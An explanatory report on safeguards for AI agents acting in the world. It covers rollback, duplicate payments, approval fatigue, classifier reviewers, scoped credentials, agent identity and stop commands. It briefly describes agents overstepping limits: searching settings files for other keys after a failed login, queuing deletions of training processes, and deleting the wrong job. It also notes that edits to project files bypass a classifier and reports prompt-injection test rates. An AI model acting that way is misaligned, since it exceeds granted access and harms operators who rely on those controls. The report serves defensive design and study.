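| AgentRewind | The conversation and project files | Immediately | Nobody: it restores saved copies |

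The last column applies to Cordon and Kairos only until they release an action. After that, Cordon can't take the action back, but it keeps a record to help someone compensate for it.

All the results above come from tests. Chen and colleagues connected Cordon to a commercial agent program, but they ran it on their own workflows and on benchmarks. Kairos's attack tests used imitation tools, so they didn't exercise the part that intercepts real files and network traffic. The researchers tested that part separately for speed. None of the tests involved real banks or customers. The papers on POLAR, Cordon, Kairos and AgentRewind don't report how often anyone has used these systems to recover from a mistake in live work.

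### When a restored agent pays twice

Going back can cause a new loss if the agent has dealt with the outside world since the checkpoint. Suppose the shop's agent has to pay the supplier $4,000 for replacement lamps:

| Time | Event | What the agent remembers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The system saves a checkpoint | The invoice is unpaid | $0 |
| 10:01 | The agent pays the invoice | The invoice is paid | $4,000 |
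| 10:05 | The agent damages a file, and the operator restores the checkpoint | The invoice is unpaid | $4,000 |
| 10:06 | The agent pays the invoice again | The invoice is paid | $8,000 |

The restoration correctly returned the agent to its state at 10:00, but the bank's records remained as they were at 10:05. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current checkpoint systems can repeat payments this way, and that these systems often keep no record of which outside actions have already happened.

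Ordinary software typically prevents duplicated effects by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label, to each request. The receiver ignores a second request with the same label. An agent can accidentally bypass this protection because the model writes the request afresh each time. The first payment might have the reference "Invoice 118" and the second "replacement lamps". If the software calculates the key from the wording, the bank receives two keys and makes two payments.

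A better defence is a lasting record of outside actions, stored where restoring the agent can't change it. The software writes an entry before it sends a payment and updates the entry when the bank replies. Any later payment has to pass a check against the record, whatever the agent's memory contains. The check should use stable details, such as the invoice number and the amount still owed, because checking the invoice number alone could block a legitimate second instalment.

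A gap remains if the computer crashes after sending the payment but before receiving the reply, because the record can't show whether the money left. Cordon resends the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the matter for review. This may delay a payment, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than a double one.

AgentRewind solves only part of this problem. Its log keeps the agent from repeating actions that came before the chosen checkpoint, but the restored agent has information about a later payment only if its note mentions that payment. The model writes the note as a summary of lessons, so it is a poor substitute for a payment record.

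### How much rollback exists?

Rollback is still rare in research on agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on such agents and related topics. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 (about 6%) offered any way to roll back decisions based on it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery worked after the information became corrupted, or what it cost.

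The researchers call these counts estimates, not a census. They searched specifically for work on rollback and other controls, so the share in the wider literature may be even lower. But the survey covers published work on stored information, not the products companies use. The share has also grown, from none of the 2023 works to just under 10% of those from 2026, and systems such as Cordon and AgentRewind do measure recovery.

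In January 2026, the US agency NIST asked about the "state of applied use" of undoes and rollbacks for an agent's unwanted actions in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The question was one of nine that NIST asked respondents to prioritize if they had little time. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the request drew more than 80 substantive comments.

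One reply came from the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. In that reply, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) calls rollback "frankly underdeveloped relative to deployment pace", and blames the outside systems that agents use more than the agents' own software. By the time anyone starts a rollback, a payment may have settled and a message may have spread. The reply therefore recommends that designers make agents prefer reversible actions and stage outward-facing actions before they take effect. It also asks for standards on how to describe reversibility and provide undo, which it ranks second only to reliable ways of shutting agents down and containing them.

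Mallah's explanation fits the experiments, where the systems that worked best kept all actions inside. But the reply is one organisation's judgement and contains no figures on how many companies can undo what their agents do.

### Who should provide undo?

The company that runs an agent can hold an action back, but once the action is sent, only the service that receives it can fully reverse it. Some services already offer this. Railway delays deletions, and Gmail keeps deleted messages in a bin. Patil and colleagues suggest two further features for services that agents use. One is a trial run that shows the user what an action would do before it becomes final. The other is a shared identifier on every request from an agent session, so the service could find all of that session's actions and perhaps roll them back together.

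Sellers have reasons to refuse reversals. If the hotel's agent could reverse its order at any time, the shop wouldn't know whether to buy more lamps or turn other customers away. It would also have to pay someone to decide which reversal requests were genuine. But customers may be more willing to let agents buy things if they can undo a bad purchase, so some sellers may offer reversals to win business. Two companies could also agree in advance to cancel a deal if an independent monitor finds that an attacker had taken control of one side's agent.

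Governments could require sellers to offer undo where they won't do so voluntarily. American card law already requires it for certain billing errors. A similar rule for agents' purchases would need a time limit and a clear list of qualifying mistakes, or sellers would be forced to accept uncertainty about which sales might be reversed.

Easy undo also creates moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Developers would have less reason to build good safeguards, and users less reason to watch their agents. Suppose an agent gets one order in 100 wrong, each reversal costs the shop $200, and checking an order takes $1 worth of the customer's time and catches any mistake. Checking 100 orders is worthwhile overall, since it costs $100 and saves $200. But if the shop pays for every reversal, the customer has little reason to spend that $100, because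 the whole saving goes to the shop.

Insurance could restore the incentive to check, depending on how customers pay for it. A flat premium of $2 an order would cover the shop's costs, but customers would pay the same whether they checked or not. With a deductible, customers would pay a fixed amount for each reversal, and in this example any amount above $100 makes checking worthwhile again. An insurer could also charge less for agents that make fewer mistakes, or refuse to cover unreliable ones, which would give developers a reason to improve them. All of this requires somebody to record how often each agent's actions need reversing.

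## What can protect people when an effect cannot be undone?

Insurance can pay for a reversed order, but it can't make a customer's published address private again. Protection against that kind of mistake has to work before the commit point. An operator can ask a person to approve the action, delay it, give the agent credentials that don't allow it, give each agent its own identity, or stop the agent in time. Each measure partly replaces a property that agents lose outside software development.

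### Human approval

A developer can discard an agent's code after seeing the result, but someone approving a payment has to decide before it is made. Approval therefore protects against an irreversible mistake only if the approver notices what is wrong with the request.

Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, which could mean that most prompts are harmless. Anthropic therefore also studied how people respond to a dangerous one. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

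The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers and may have been less careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so fatigue, not low stakes, explains the decline. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* compares the problem to an attack on ordinary logins, in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until they approve one without thinking.

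People might refuse more dangerous actions if the software asked for approval less often and at better moments. Waghmare and Sufi tested several rules for choosing those moments on 2,158 recorded AgentDojo and τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. They went through the recorded tool calls and marked where each rule would have paused for approval, without running the agent again.

Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack, which succeeded in 47. In 29 of the 47, the researchers could link the attack to a particular action.

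| When the software asks | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Under the researchers' guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Under the same guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard keeps track of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard requests approval before every action that could send data out, unless the operator has already approved the destination. Opening a web page can be such an action, because the browser sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. An attacker can get an agent to put a password into that address.

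All 11 of the guard's extra catches depend on treating web visits as risky. When the researchers counted these visits as ordinary reading, the guard did no better than the simple rule about changes. Treating them as risky added only 13 requests in these harmless runs, but a browser agent opens pages constantly, so the same guard could interrupt it at almost every step unless the operator approved many sites in advance.

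Even in these tests, the guard paused for approval on more than one in five of the harmless calls. A pause prevents harm only when the person refuses. If reviewers refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, pausing all 29 harmful actions would stop about four of them. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it shows why the number of pauses is a poor measure of safety.

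An agent can also ask for approval less often if a person approves a whole plan at once. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for fatigue, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But a plan to "pay the box supplier" could look sensible and still lead to a payment of £840 instead of £480.

### A second model as the approver

Some companies now let another AI model handle most approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier, a model that reviews Claude Code's actions, stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have been only slightly safer than relying on the classifier alone.

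Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text an attacker has hidden in those files or pages doesn't reach it directly. A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first one blocked.

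The second check greatly reduces needless interruptions, but it also lets more unwanted actions through:

| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Real unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic tested the classifier on only 52 real unwanted actions, so the 17% miss rate is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history.

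The classifier seems weakest when it is unclear what an agent has permission to do. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios about running software systems. The 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment came from plainly dangerous commands, so a company that gives its agents vague instructions shouldn't rely on that figure.

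*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that the coding tool Cursor instead lets its classifier open files before it decides, because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script does. Reading the files gives the classifier better information but also exposes it to any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It explains each block to the agent, which often finds a safer method, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted. These figures measure convenience, and Cursor doesn't report how many dangerous actions get through.

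Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

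### Drafts and delayed sending

Drafts and delays replace some of the staging that a Git branch provides. The agent can draft an email or payment for a person to send, or the software can send it after a set time unless somebody cancels. If nobody is available to review it, a draft stays unsent, but a delayed email or payment goes out.

A delay helps only if a person or program checks the action before it takes effect. Suppose the shop's agent enters supplier payments during the day and the software sends them to the bank at 17:00. If a program compares each payment with the original order at 16:00, it will find the £840 payment for a £480 order. A payment entered at 16:30 would miss the check, so the software should hold it until the next day.

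The right delay depends on how long people take to notice a mistake and how long the task can wait. A payment due to a supplier within 30 days can wait until tomorrow, but a customer locked out of an account needs help sooner, and waiting a day to buy a lamp may mean missing a sale that ends at midnight. The tests of Kairos showed that delays also make the agent's own work harder when its next step depends on a reply.

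Drafting an email is a safeguard only if the agent can't also send it. The mailbox's permissions have to block sending, because an instruction to wait can disappear from the conversation, as Summer Yue's did.

An edit can also look like a draft when it has already taken effect. Anthropic's classifier doesn't examine edits to files inside the project, because people can review them through version control. That is reasonable for most code, but if a running system reads its settings directly from the project folder, an edit takes effect as soon as the agent saves it. Machine Heart reports that many of the risky changes in its 128 scenarios bypassed the classifier through such edits.

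### Credentials and spending limits confined to the task

An agent that buys from a real shop can't work in a sealed copy of it, but its credentials can still partly contain it. A credential for the box order might allow one payment to the supplier, of at most £480, before 17:00. The bank would then reject the £840 payment whatever the agent had read on the invoice. The limit has to come from the original order, though. If the agent sets it after misreading the invoice, the bank will accept the wrong payment.

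Many agents have much broader credentials. NIST warns about API keys, long codes that give a program access to a service. A key usually gives broad access and doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it. People often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Newer standards let an operator request permission for a particular action, or tie a credential to a second secret so that a thief can't use the credential without that secret. NIST (2026) finalised separate guidance in September on protecting access tokens, another common kind of credential.

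The main difficulty is predicting what the agent will need. If the limit is too tight, the agent can't finish. According to Gomes and McPeak, some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. People respond to tight limits by widening the agent's permissions. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands. Many of these allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

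An agent that is blocked may also look for another credential. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching settings files for other keys. The PocketOS agent found its key in a similar way. A narrow credential therefore provides little protection if a broader one is stored where the agent can find it.

Spending limits also fail to prevent the many kinds of harm that involve no spending. A £500 limit caps what the shop can lose through bad purchases, provided it covers the total and not just each payment. But the agent can still email the whole customer list to a stranger. To guard against that, the operator has to limit which data the agent can read and where it can send information.

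### A separate identity for each agent

Giving an agent its own identity, instead of having it work through an employee's account, lets people tell which of the two took an action. It also makes the agent easier to stop, since the operator can disable it without locking the employee out.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking it to the person or system that operates it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this link to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing everybody the driver's name. Similarly, a shop could learn that a real person is responsible for an agent, but find out who it is only if there is a dispute.

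The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts that other systems can verify, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would check them again before every critical operation. This should reveal whether someone has replaced the agent's program. The checks would probably miss a prompt injection, which changes what the agent does without changing its code or model.

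Knowing an agent's identity also doesn't establish that its action was right. Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance warning that a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. Identity helps people investigate and limit further damage, but it prevents the first mistake only when another system uses it to refuse the action.

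Companies can give identities to agents that work in their own systems, but must then maintain a register of the agents and their permissions. Identifying agents is harder in online shopping, because if a customer gives an agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says that work on separate logins for consumers' agents is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the safe method is also easy. Chan and colleagues say that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so an early adopter may get little benefit.

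Standards for agent identity are also still developing. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which works on login standards, describes the identity systems that agents depend on as "still maturing". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on the subject in October. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for a related NIST project, was still inviting comments.

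### Stopping an agent mid-task

As Yue found with OpenClaw, a dependable stop command has to work outside the model. It also has to do more than end the program:

1. The software refuses any new tool calls from the agent.
2. It finds out what happened to calls already under way, such as a payment that the bank hasn't confirmed.
3. It cancels the agent's credentials, including any that the agent has passed to other agents.
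4. A person or a prepared routine finishes, reverses or hands over the half-done work.

A safe stopping state is easy to forget, but a software agent needs one just as a machine does. If an agent might be stopped partway through changing a hotel booking, the operator could prepare a separate clean-up credential that allows only a few actions, such as restoring the old room.

An agent can also leave instructions that other software will carry out later. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, stopping the agent might not have prevented the deletions, because somebody would also have had to empty the queue.

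#### Credentials already issued

Ending an agent's program doesn't cancel its credentials, and a copied credential may still work. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a system whose credentials expire after five minutes by default. An agent on a longer task can renew them a limited number of times, with the same permissions or fewer. The operator can also cancel a single credential, or all credentials held by one agent, issued for one task, or passed along a chain of agents. A cancellation takes effect throughout the system in under 30 seconds.

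That is fast enough to interrupt an agent working through a thousand emails, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Cancelling a credential also doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted.

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when nobody notices a problem, but they can also cause one. If a credential expires between two steps that belong together, the job is left half done, just as it would be after a badly timed stop. The software should therefore check that the credential will last long enough to complete all such steps before it starts the first.

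#### Stopping without a person

Claude Code automatically stops an agent after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. It then asks the user to decide, or ends the program if no user is available. These limits give a well-meaning agent some chances to find a safer method, but prevent it from endlessly testing what the classifier will allow. They count only blocked actions, however, so they don't stop an agent from taking a single disastrous action that the classifier approves.

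### Should the environment or the model provide the protection?

All five measures change the agent's environment. Developers can also train the model to recognise a risky action and ask before taking it. Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more trust.

Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that protection should come from the agent's software environment. Training and written instructions can improve a model's judgement, but they don't prevent it from acting on a bad judgement. An attacker who takes control of the model also gets past any rules that exist only inside it. Fokou built a system that separates the model from the software that carries out its actions, with an independent check between them. The tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, so harmful tool calls went straight to the check, which blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its normal setting and all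 of them in its strictest.

Fokou's test cases can't replace testing by attackers who study the system, but the reasoning is sound. Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee also supports it, because blocking the address would have stopped the leak when Claude's judgement failed.

One argument for training agents to use judgement is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. Anthropic says its own list of permissions that are too broad to keep cannot be complete. In one case from the company's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A credential that allows the user to cancel jobs wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and a rule against all cancellations would stop the agent from doing what the user asked. The best response was to ask which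 job the user meant.

Models can learn to ask, though the ImpossibleBench results show how unevenly they use the option to stop and call a person.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs compares the two kinds of protection more directly. The company ran the agents with and without an automatic reviewer on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
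|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. But the Claude models did much better without a reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, so a model's own resistance can matter more than a reviewer. The Claude models resisted so well alone that the test can't show how much their reviewer helped.

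The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the gap between the companies may be different now. The test also covers only prompt injection, and a model that resists it may still misinterpret its user's request or go too far to finish a task.

The reviewers don't clearly belong to either side of the dispute, because they are trained models that sit outside the agent and can block its actions. They have to judge what the user wanted, and Anthropic's results show that they often get this wrong. Fokou's system is also hard to classify, because it uses fixed rules for most decisions and a language model for some of the difficult ones.

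The environment is the better place for limits that an operator can state exactly and that must not be broken even once. The shop can forbid payments above a certain amount or transfers of customer records to unknown addresses. Anthropic similarly has a category of "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

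Within those limits, the agent still has to judge what its user meant, and better training helps most with that judgment. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with road safety, which relies on trained drivers as well as traffic lights.

### The five measures in practice

The balance between the measures depends on when an effect becomes final. A web purchase usually becomes final with the click that places the order. An invoice payment becomes final when the bank sends the money, which may be days after the agent enters the bill. A laboratory robot can produce final effects several times in one experiment, whenever it mixes or heats something.

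| Measure | Web purchase | Invoice | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The user confirms the item, total price and address before the order | A manager compares the bill with the original order | A chemist approves the materials, quantities and temperatures |
| Draft or delay | The agent fills the basket and leaves the last click to the user, who may miss a sale | The software holds payments until after a daily check | The software holds the whole plan for review, because a reaction may not wait once it starts |
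| Limited credentials | A card that works once, at one shop, up to a set price | Permission to pay known suppliers the amounts on their orders | A controller that accepts only approved substances and safe settings |
| Separate identity | The shop can tell the agent from the customer, if it supports such identities | The accounts show which agent entered the bill and who approved it | Each sample's record names the agent, its software version and the responsible chemist |
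| Stop command | Cancels the agent's access and checks whether the order went through | Blocks unsent payments and asks the bank about the rest | Stops the robots safely, keeps any necessary cooling on and clears the queue of experiments |
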